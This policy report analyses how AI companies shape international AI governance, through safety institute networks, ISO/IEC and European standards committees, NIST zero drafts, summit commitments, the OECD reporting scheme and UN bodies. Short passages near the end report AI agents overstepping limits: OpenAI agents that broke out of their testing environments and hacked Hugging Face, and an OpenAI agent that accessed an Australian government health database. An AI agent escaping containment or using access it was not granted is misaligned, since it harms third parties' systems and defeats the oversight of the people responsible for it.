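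The Network tells evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores or with other evaluations, and to investigate large differences. It gives this advice, which has no visible source, because a hosting company may make a model perform worse by compressing it to save money or by setting it up wrongly.

Checking a test for faults when its score differs from the developer's is sensible, since such faults are common. But it helps developers a little, because an evaluator who gets a much lower score will look for a fault, while one who matches an inflated score has no particular reason to. The Network could correct this by asking for the same checks when the scores agree.

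Even when the guide closely matches a comment, the comment may not be the reason. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the researchers' own work on the reliability of AI agents, and the Network's guide cites the same work. But Princeton researchers had also written papers with British institute staff, four of which are in the bibliography, so the Network may well have known about the work without the comment.

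### How companies can be let in

Before the Network launched in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, who could vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Countries that had only begun to work on AI safety would be associate members, who could join working groups and see some of the shared material but not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could become observers.

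Observers would have no formal part in decisions and would contribute only to particular working groups. Adan and colleagues suggest standardised evaluation methods, definitions of dangerous capabilities, and model documentation as topics, because companies have much of the expertise. They think groups with a single project and an end date would suit companies best, because if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project and the members could choose not to invite the same companies again.

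Their main worry is that companies could capture the Network, or appear to. They suggest inviting companies only to some meetings, taking companies' views through formal consultations, or publishing what influence companies had. They also propose admitting only companies that keep the voluntary safety commitments made at the White House and in Seoul, which would give companies another reason to keep them. They advise against including companies by default in any group that decides the Network's priorities.

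Adan and colleagues advise against having the Network as a whole test unreleased models. A single arrangement would spare companies from dealing with several institutes and let more institutes run tests. But it would also spread sensitive details among countries with uneven security, some of which may see each other as rivals. Companies would be wary of sharing with a regulator, and the Network has no way to pressure them. Adan and colleagues therefore propose leaving model access to agreements between a company and a single institute.

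| | The 2024 proposal | The Network's practice in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of companies | Observers without a vote | Guests at meetings |
| Conditions for entry | Core members set criteria, such as keeping earlier promises | No published criteria |
| Where they take part | Selected working groups | Discussions beside scientific conferences |
| Influence on priorities | Little or none | Discussions with industry helped produce the open questions |
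| Access to unreleased models | Through individual institutes | Through individual institutes |
| What outsiders can learn | Depends on the safeguards chosen; could include each company's influence | That industry attended, but not which companies |

Current practice looks more cautious than the proposal because companies have no formal status, but in one respect it gives them more influence. Members later wrote papers on three of the five open questions from the San Diego discussions, so industry helped choose the topics. That is close to the work on priorities that Adan and colleagues wanted to protect.

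The proposal would require somebody to judge whether a company had kept its promises, which a network with no secretariat and no power over companies is badly placed to do. Start-ups that were never asked to make those promises would need another way to take part. The suggested topics are also less harmless than they seem, since a definition or testing method can favour one company's models over another's.

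On balance, named observers would still be better than anonymous guests. Outsiders could at least see which companies were involved in which topics, and companies that were left out could ask why. The Network would need to offer civil society groups and smaller testing firms the same status, and probably help them with travel costs, or the observers would mostly be large developers. It should also leave the final drafting to its members, since a working group can take a company's evidence without letting the company edit the conclusions.

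### Names, dissent and open questions

Companies' need for confidentiality justifies leaving some remarks unattributed, but it doesn't justify hiding who attended. The Network could publish a list of participants and attribute the main arguments to groups, such as "most developers" or "two civil society organisations".

Even this much would clear up an ambiguity in the February text. UK AISI presents the areas of consensus as the view of Network members, but attributes the open questions to discussions between members and the AI industry. It writes that "attendees" did not reach consensus on report templates. Readers cannot tell whether governments disagreed with one another, or agreed but a company objected. If the Network counts guests' objections when it decides whether a point is settled, a company can keep a question open without having a vote. There is no evidence that this happened,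 but the wording does not rule it out.

The guide records no dissent by members either. They may all have agreed, or they may have removed anything a member disliked. Adan and colleagues had warned that cooperation among members with different priorities could be reduced to the lowest common denominator, and they recommended smaller working groups partly for that reason.

The network can also keep a stronger sentence by recording one member's objection in a footnote. But members may then start adding footnotes to please companies at home, and an evaluator running a test needs one procedure rather than several. For a technical guide, the best solution is probably a text without such footnotes, plus a short separate note on what the members considered and dropped.

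Leaving a question open is honest when the evidence is thin, but it can still put small firms at a disadvantage. For example, the Network has not settled whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice. A large testing firm can avoid the problem by running the full version, while a small one has to guess whether the cheaper version is acceptable, and its customers may reject the result. If the same question stays open in successive texts, members should ask who benefits from the delay.

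The Network also gave some answers without fully committing to them. For example, it recommends using 70–80% of the questions for tuning, but explains in a footnote that this is a rule of thumb and that the number of questions usually matters more than the share. This gives new evaluators a starting figure while leaving experienced ones free to choose another.

For three of the open questions, the Network let a single member publish a paper. This meant France could advise evaluators to start with light tests without needing the other nine members to agree. This approach is quick, and it gives the Network a paper to respond to later. But readers may mistake a French paper for the Network's position, and companies that want to influence the answer need to persuade only one institute. Members who write such papers should therefore list the companies they consulted and publish any objections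 from other members with the paper.

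## Carrying industry input into international standards committees

International standards are voluntary, like the Network's guide, but laws and contracts often refer to them, so their wording can matter for many years. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides, places much of the AI standards work in SC 42, the joint committee of ISO and IEC. SC 42 published its basic AI vocabulary in 2022, a year before the first AI safety institutes existed, so the institutes came late to a process that companies already know well.

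### From proposal to published standard

Only a few kinds of body can propose a new standard, including national standards organisations (such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in the United Kingdom), other committees, and international associations with a recognised link to SC 42. A company or a safety institute has to persuade one of them to make the proposal. The proposer nominates a project leader and should attach a first draft, or at least an outline. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the stages in their shared directives, though SC 42's parent committee can vary some details.

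| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | How a company can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Help a national body write the proposal |
| Working draft | A group of experts writes the text | Until the experts agree | Have employees appointed as experts |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Suggest comments in a mirror committee |
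| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks | Argue for a national vote |
| Final approval | National bodies vote on a fixed text | 6 weeks | Argue for a national vote; technical changes are no longer possible |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | | |

Participating members are countries that have committed to working on the committee. Two-thirds of those voting must support a new project, and at least five must offer experts. The experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent the country that appointed them.

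The committee has to respond to every comment on its draft, so a company that gets its point into a country's comments can at least expect an answer. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair must try to resolve such opposition but can go ahead if that fails.

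A standard usually takes about three years to develop. ISO and IEC cancel projects that have not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, unless the committee gets an extension of up to a year. The comment and voting periods alone normally take at least 38 weeks. If SC 42 had started a project at the end of 2024, when the American and British institutes tested o1, the final vote might not happen until the end of 2027.

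### How a minority can block a draft

All of ISO's full members can vote on an enquiry draft, and the committee's participating members must. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. The same rule applies to the final vote.

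The invented numbers below show how the two conditions work together.

| Situation | Participating members | Other countries | Two-thirds in favour? | At most a quarter against? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine countries object | 21 for, 9 against | 2 for | Yes: 70% | No: 9 of 32, or 28% | Fails |
| Four more outside countries vote for it | 21 for, 9 against | 6 for | Yes: 70% | Yes: 9 of 36, or 25% | Passes |
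| Two of the nine objectors give no technical reasons | 21 for, 7 valid votes against | 2 for | Yes: 75% | Yes: 7 of 30, or 23% | Passes |
| Outsiders like the draft but the committee is divided | 19 for, 11 against | 20 for | No: 63% | Yes: 11 of 50, or 22% | Fails |

If 23 countries vote for a standard and nine vote against it, the standard fails. A company can therefore block a draft with the support of just over a quarter of the voting countries, but it needs about three times as many to get one approved.

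The requirement for technical comments can also help companies. If a national body with few AI experts dislikes a draft for political reasons, a developer's engineers can supply the technical objection the body needs for its vote to count.

A failed vote doesn't necessarily end the project. The chair can send out a revised draft for another eight-week vote, return the draft to the comment stage, or turn it into a technical specification, which has less standing than a standard. But the 36-month limit still applies, so opponents who cannot persuade the committee may be able to stop the project by delaying it past the deadline.

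### One company in several mirror committees

Each country's vote normally follows the position of its national mirror committee. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, examined the few European committees that publish their members. Industry made up more than half of the French and British committees and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. An officer on one national committee said that in practice about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

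A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch, as long as it pays the fees. Suppose it has staff on 12 of the 36 mirror committees in the second example above, where the draft only just passes. If the company persuades one supporting committee to abstain, the nine votes against make up 26% of the remaining 35, and the draft fails. The company can try this in up to 12 committees, while a start-up with a single office can try it in only one.

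The members of a mirror committee have to agree on a position, and the head of the delegation must present it even if their employer dislikes it, so no company can dictate the committee's vote. But someone who chairs a committee or heads a delegation usually has time to follow the details, so others tend to listen to them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations to the European AI standards committee.

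The same thing can happen in the groups that write the text. An AI standards expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Colleagues may agree just because they know the same product, but a chair who judges consensus by the number of countries would still count one company's view seven times.

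ISO/IEC let a committee limit how many experts each country appoints to a working group, but one employer can still fill places in several delegations. The chair could correct for this by asking every expert to name their employer, and consultants to name the client paying them. Several experts from one company could still explain a technical problem, but the chair would treat them as a single interest.

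### Who sits on the European committee

The best-documented dispute over membership concerns JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asked the two bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems, and JTC 21 is writing them. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume they meet the AI Act requirements the standard covers. SC 42's standards also matter here because European bodies often adopt international standards.

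CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned the committee, adding others clearly described in posts as involved, and checking sources such as conference profiles.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
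| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, but Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The count is incomplete, as the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the combined share working for corporations or consultancies could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing 57 did, to 68%, if all of them did, compared with 55% in the count. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership, which could bias the count, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

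In the same January 2025 reply, the European Commission agreed that industry had a majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, however, the Commission cited a questionnaire to the European Ombudsman in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire came from JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness. The Commission gave no response rate, and the full results are on an internal platform. The independent experts could include some of the people whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as consultants.

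The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that only people with technical and industry expertise can turn legal requirements into specifications, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include many engineers on the committees, since someone who has never prepared training data may not notice that a proposed check is impossible. But the AI Act also requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without setting a level, and knowing how to build the system does not show how much risk the people affected should bear.

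ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows how much can depend on who writes the first version. A Microsoft employee edited it, and according to one expert on both SC 42 and JTC 21, American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable because it covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged this definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed work on the European replacement by more than a year.

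Groups outside big business have some influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and the European trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the main European consumer group in this field an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. These organisations can take part in the discussions but have no vote.

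Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman and asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the committee's minutes to be published. The Commission replied that its usual conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. Even if so, publishing experts' employers would not exclude anyone. The Ombudswoman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

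### What an institute can add

An institute cannot vote in SC 42 because each country has only one member, its national standards body. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort suggests that institutes should advise these bodies and try to have their own staff appointed to working groups. Most national bodies lack deep expertise in AI and rely on the organisations they consult, which makes them vulnerable to capture. Fort argues that an institute acting as the main adviser could prevent this because it would have both technical knowledge and a duty to the public.

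An institute is most useful when it has evidence of its own. For example, if a company tells a mirror committee that testers can rely on an AI judge without checking its scores, an institute's expert can cite the Network's joint test of agents, in which AI judges often disagreed with human reviewers. A consumer group may suspect the same problem but seldom has the data to show it.

NIST already does much of what Fort proposes. It gathers stakeholders' views, forms its own and presents them in standards bodies. It has contributed to SC 42's work on red-teaming and the risks of generative AI, and provides the editor for a standard on reporting AI incidents. However, NIST's slides list this as the role of its Information Technology Laboratory, while CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. CAISI's findings can influence a standard only if its staff share them with the laboratory,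 and confidentiality may limit what they can share. Government agencies are also just "one set of stakeholders among many" in the American system.

The Network could also ask to join an SC 42 working group itself. Non-profit organisations with relevant expertise, including industry consortia, can join if two-thirds of the participating members who vote agree. They may help write the text but cannot vote or propose new standards. The Network has no secretariat and might struggle to qualify, so submitting its guides through a member's national standards body is probably easier.

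Fort compares three possible groupings of countries on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness is how quickly a grouping can write and revise standards. Legitimacy depends on broad participation, the support of the countries concerned and protection from industry capture. Expertise is the technical knowledge available to its members.

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
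|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven original Seoul signatories, through their institutes | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42's broad membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

The groupings can work side by side, and the first could later submit its standards to SC 42.

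Fort argued for the Seoul group on the assumption that like-minded countries could agree quickly. The Network, which includes most of those countries, took 20 months from its launch to publish its first best practice guide. That is faster than SC 42's three years, but the guide covers only one kind of test and sets no safety thresholds. The countries are also less like-minded than they were in 2024, as CAISI's new mandate and the dispute over British access to American models show.

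A grouping built around the United States and China also looks harder to achieve. Fort already considered American suspicion of China the main obstacle, and NIST now describes combating "adversaries' growing influence" as part of its standards work in its slides. The two countries still meet in SC 42. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm was chairing the committee.

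The ratings for SC 42 probably need the most revision. Fort rates its expertise as low because the national bodies are generalists, but company specialists write much of the text, so the committee has more expertise than the rating suggests. Fort rates its legitimacy as high partly because so many countries take part, with 39 participating members in August 2024. The number of countries matters less if the same few companies sit on many of the mirror committees.

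This strengthens the case for sending institute staff to SC 42, provided they can act independently. The British institute fits Fort's description better than CAISI does, because CAISI's instructions include promoting American industry.

### NIST's zero drafts

Whoever supplies the first draft of a standard has an advantage, because other experts then have to argue for changes. Large companies can often adapt an internal policy, while a university or consumer group may have nothing ready. In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot project to write first drafts with public input. It calls them "zero drafts" because they come before a standards body starts work.

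NIST proposes topics and asks which matter most. It then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. Finally, it submits the revised draft to a standards body as a proposal. For SC 42, the proposal would have to go through ANSI or another authorised proposer, so companies on the American mirror committee could influence it again.

Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists four sources of input: emails, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, a working group of government agencies, and the NIST-led consortium. Anyone can email, and consortium members can also contribute through the consortium.

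| Topic offered by NIST | Status at the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public documentation of models and datasets | First full draft published; comments open until 16 September |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline published; no full draft yet |
| Concepts and terms for the parts of AI systems and those involved | Not in the pilot |
| Technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content | Not in the pilot |

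NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) for the documentation draft put NIST's reasoning in italics or boxes to separate it from the planned content, so reviewers could object to the reasoning as well as the content. The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026. It lists what developers should or could publish about a model or dataset. The next revision may be the last before NIST submits the text to a standards body.

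Readers can trace some of the requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business association, welcomed the outline's attention to public-facing documentation and suggested standardising it further. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the digital rights group asked NIST to acknowledge the importance of documenting whole systems, arguing that many serious risks come from the way components interact. NIST's scope covers public documentation of models and datasets, which is closer to what the Chamber wanted. The Chamber may not have caused this, because the outline already included public-facing documentation.

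The project's main strength is this public record, which NIST keeps for both zero drafts. The record becomes less useful once a standards body takes over a draft, because most committee papers are not public. An outsider could compare the zero draft with the published standard but might not learn who asked for a change.

It is too early to tell whether zero drafts save time. NIST published the first full draft 16 months after announcing the project. If SC 42 then takes its usual three years, the standard will appear around the end of the decade. The draft will have saved time only if starting from a well-prepared text helps the committee agree much sooner than usual.

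### The Appia Foundation

Even a finished standard leaves open what counts as proof that a company meets it. If a standard requires developers to test a chatbot for harmful answers, an assessor still has to decide whether 50 test questions are enough or 5,000 are needed. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 17 June, plans to fill this gap with public specifications.

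Appia started with 13 members. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop AI models, while Armilla AI, Naaia and Nemko sell compliance or testing services. The others are Mastercard, the chip designer Arm, and the industrial and telecoms companies Ericsson, Siemens, Omron, Schneider Electric and Mitsubishi Electric. None of the 13 is a government body, a university or a consumer group.

The foundation plans two layers of specifications, one for requirements and guidance and another to help assessors. Together they are meant to provide test criteria, evaluation guidelines and a classification of components. Companies could also pass evidence to their customers. For example, a bank that builds a loan assistant on a Google model could reuse Google's evidence about the model and assess only the parts it added. This would save small firms a lot of work, but an error in Google's evidence would affect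 every customer that relied on it.

The Linux Foundation calls Appia a "connecting layer" that translates international standards into criteria that assessors can check, which suggests that others will continue to set the standards. But at least two members seem to expect Appia to do more than translate. Google says it joined to "help develop global AI safety standards", and OpenAI hopes Appia will turn the practices of frontier developers into "open specifications and technical standards".

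The distinction may not matter much in practice. A developer that helps to choose 50 test questions instead of 5,000 changes what the standard requires, even though its text stays the same. Governments that refer to Appia's specifications should check each criterion against the standard it is based on, and ask who proposed any that require more or less than the standard does. Institutes could help by applying the criteria to models with known weaknesses to see whether they fail as they should.

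## Carrying industry input into summits, G7 and OECD schemes, and the United Nations

A standards committee has to answer comments and count votes. Political processes have few such rules, so a company's influence depends more on who invites it and who drafts the text. Political processes can also move much faster. Over three days in September 2026, OpenAI published a plan for global AI standards, leaders from 21 countries called for mandatory testing, and OpenAI's chief executive briefed the UN Security Council.

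### Promises made at summits

At most AI summits, governments sign a declaration and companies sign separate promises. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining at what point a model's risks become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

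Each company chose its own thresholds. Under the commitments, companies should seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", so an institute can advise companies based in its country. OpenAI would turn to the American institute and Naver to the Korean one. Kenya has no frontier developer, so its institute cannot expect a say in the thresholds for models that Kenyans use.

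The British institute also helped with the frameworks. In November 2024 it held a conference near San Francisco with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, where signatories and researchers discussed what a good framework should contain. By spring 2025, the evaluation nonprofit METR had counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty.

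The promise has influenced later rules even though it is not enforced. California's SB 53 later required large frontier developers to publish such a framework, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must write one too. Lawmakers adopted a format that companies had already accepted, and kept the feature most convenient for companies, which is that the developer largely decides how much risk is too much.

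At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading international developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve evaluations in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises reflect the Indian hosts' aim of focusing the summit on AI's impact on development, and neither concerns severe risks.

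The first promise required little extra work from some of the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots. The second concerns a subject the Network's institutes already knew from their joint tests, so they could check whether models improve in Telugu or Swahili. Outsiders could check the Seoul promise by looking for a document, but it is hard to tell when a company has done enough to "strengthen" its evaluations.

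### The Hiroshima reporting scheme

The G7 agreed on its Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023, which lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 had no way to find out whether anyone followed the code, so it asked the OECD to build a reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, protect their models and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

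Companies helped to write the questions. Between July and September 2024, 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft and commented on it. When the OECD launched the final version, it thanked Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, for contributing, and said they had pledged to complete it. Such a pilot is useful because a company's staff can tell whether a question is clear and how long it takes to answer. But they can also tell which questions would be awkward for the company, and may describe those as unclear.

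The OECD published the first reports in April 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce took part, as did many Japanese companies, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. The process began under Japan's G7 presidency and the Japanese government promoted the scheme, which probably explains why so many Japanese companies joined. None of the first 20 organisations to report was a Chinese developer.

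The institutes have no formal part in the OECD reporting scheme. The OECD does not check companies' answers against evidence, and the answers are hard to compare because companies write them in free text. An institute that has tested a company's model could often tell whether the company's description is accurate, but its testing agreement may prevent it from saying so. A modest improvement would be to ask companies which outside bodies tested the model and whether those bodies may comment on the report.

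Companies also have a permanent channel at the OECD. Business at OECD, an official advisory body, presents the views of national business federations. Trade unions and civil society have their own advisory bodies. This arrangement is more orderly than summit invitations because it is clear whom each body represents.

G7 leaders also hear from company heads directly. At their 2026 summit in France, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for American leadership on AI. Capacity reports that the Trump administration had forced Anthropic's latest models offline five days earlier. President Macron welcomed the fact that American officials now saw frontier models as potentially dangerous, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist". Because Amodei addressed the leaders directly, not through an institute, his claims could only be checked afterwards.

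### The International AI Safety Report

Governments have also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by independent experts. It grew out of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of an advisory panel, and the British institute hosts the report's secretariat.

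People who work for AI companies review drafts alongside academics and civil society groups. They can correct a mistake or point to a result the writers have missed, but they cannot insist on changes because Bengio and the expert writers have full discretion over the content. Governments cannot insist on changes either, whereas ten members had to agree on the Network's guide. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so a company has less to gain from lobbying its writers.

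Company influence is more likely to come through the report's sources, because much of the evidence on the newest models is in documents that their developers publish. If a developer publishes reassuring test results and withholds worrying ones, even independent writers can cite only the reassuring ones. The institutes can partly correct this by publishing their own test results. The acknowledgements show who reviewed the report but not what they asked for. Publishing the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for its reports, would solve that problem with little extra work.

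### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other interested groups together to discuss it.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but disclosing a conflict does not exclude them. Someone employed by an AI company can therefore serve, and in theory one company could fill two seats. Companies have no right to approve the Panel's reports, which are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

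The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) reports that 170 countries attended alongside industry and civil society. Companies can speak there, but the meeting ends with a summary by its co-chairs instead of a negotiated text. A company that wants its point in the record therefore has to convince the co-chairs, who can leave the point out without giving a reason.

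Industry was also present, less obviously, through Finlay, who led the work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI with Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose founders include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and which now has many academic and civil society members too. Its views are not simply those of its founders. For example, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want published safety protocols and independent tests before any release. Even so, delegates in Geneva should have known about Finlay's connection to industry.

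National institutes have no seats on the Panel or in the Dialogue, but their staff can advise a national delegation, and the Panel can use their published tests. Institutes could be most useful when something goes wrong. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (de Mooij, 2026) reports that the Panel described the incident in detail about two months later. OpenAI itself had disclosed the incident. An institute that had examined the agents could have told the Panel whether the company's account was complete.

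### OpenAI's plan for the institutes

OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The company asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models. It was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, its term for AI systems taking over more of the work of developing their successors. Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reports that several industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown.

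OpenAI wants to build on the national institutes, with standard-setting running through CAISI and national industry bodies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three areas the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress towards self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company
- how people should oversee that research, and what should trigger an immediate human review
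- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". OpenAI compares this arrangement with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their national authority.

The comparison with aviation makes OpenAI's plan look slightly stronger than it is. Countries set their own aviation law, but nearly all of them require a certificate before an aircraft may carry passengers, and they apply common standards when they issue it. OpenAI's plan includes shared standards but leaves each government to decide whether to require a certificate. A government could still base a licensing law on these standards, since OpenAI can propose what they contain but can't decide how legislators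 use them.

Constantin lists the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The list includes Germany and India, which are not in the Network, and omits the EU AI Office, which is a member and the only one that can fine OpenAI. OpenAI may simply have listed countries and not thought of the EU. But a process without the AI Office would lack the member best placed to turn a technical standard into a legal duty.

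Other members would also have reason to worry about CAISI's central role, because its mandate includes resisting burdensome foreign regulation. OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, and that the work should consult developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics. Constantin's account of the plan does not mention consumer groups or trade unions, or identify the "national industry bodies" that would take part. In the United States, the standards authority that OpenAI was planning with Anthropic and Google would be an obvious candidate. OpenAI could then propose a standard to CAISI and also help decide the industry body's position on it.

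In a separate policy document that month, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". It also said it would advocate compatible international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. That goal is much more ambitious than a common way of measuring progress, and it would require someone with the authority to make the decision.

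The proposal mixes evidence with preference. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident as a preview of what careless self-improvement could bring, although it said self-improvement had not directly caused the incident. Institutes can investigate what the agents did and whether the proposed severity levels would have covered it. Excluding approval requirements from the standards is a preference that no test can validate, and officials should record it as one.

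### What governments asked for in the same week

On the same Monday, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by leaders and ministers with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to The Next Web's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The initial signatories included half of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission, the EU. The UK, France, Japan and the United States were not among the initial signatories.

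| | OpenAI's proposal | The joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Shared methods of measurement, but no compulsory review in the standards | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation |
| Access for outside testers | Independent experts help develop the standards | Qualified evaluators get enough access to assess the risks |
| Incidents | Common severity levels and reporting | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents |
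| Who leads | The United States, with CAISI, other institutes and industry bodies | Governments, regional organisations and UN member states |
| A new international body | A mechanism linking national and international standards | UN members should explore one that can set standards and enable verification |
| Role of national law | Each government decides what to adopt | Not spelled out |

The two sides agree most closely on incidents, and an event that week showed why. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If developers and governments use the same severity levels, an official in Canberra can tell whether an event in another country needs urgent attention. OpenAI would also benefit from helping to define those levels, because its agents had caused the two best-known incidents of the season.

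They differ most on compulsory testing, though the leaders' wording is open to interpretation. The leaders called on *companies* to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing. A developer could read this as a request to make testing compulsory under its own internal rules, as many already do, while a campaigner could read it as a demand for a law. Such ambiguity often helps a text attract signatures, but it postpones the argument until somebody has to apply the text.

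Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities, with independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company therefore accepts a compulsory test in the United States but does not want the international standards to impose one. These positions are compatible if OpenAI trusts national governments more than an international body. They also suit a company that would rather face one binding test at home than a different one in every market. Foreign officials who hear only the international proposal may underestimate how much regulation OpenAI is prepared to accept.

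Industry's one visible contribution to the joint statement is in its justification, where the leaders cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Companies had helped to put the risk on the agenda, and many governments then asked for a stronger remedy than OpenAI had proposed. Similar wording in the statement and OpenAI's proposal, especially on incidents, is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence without earlier drafts, because both texts came out on the same day.

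### Sam Altman at the Security Council

France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. De Mooij describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The speakers from industry were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. They included representatives of the company whose agents had broken out and the company those agents had hacked.

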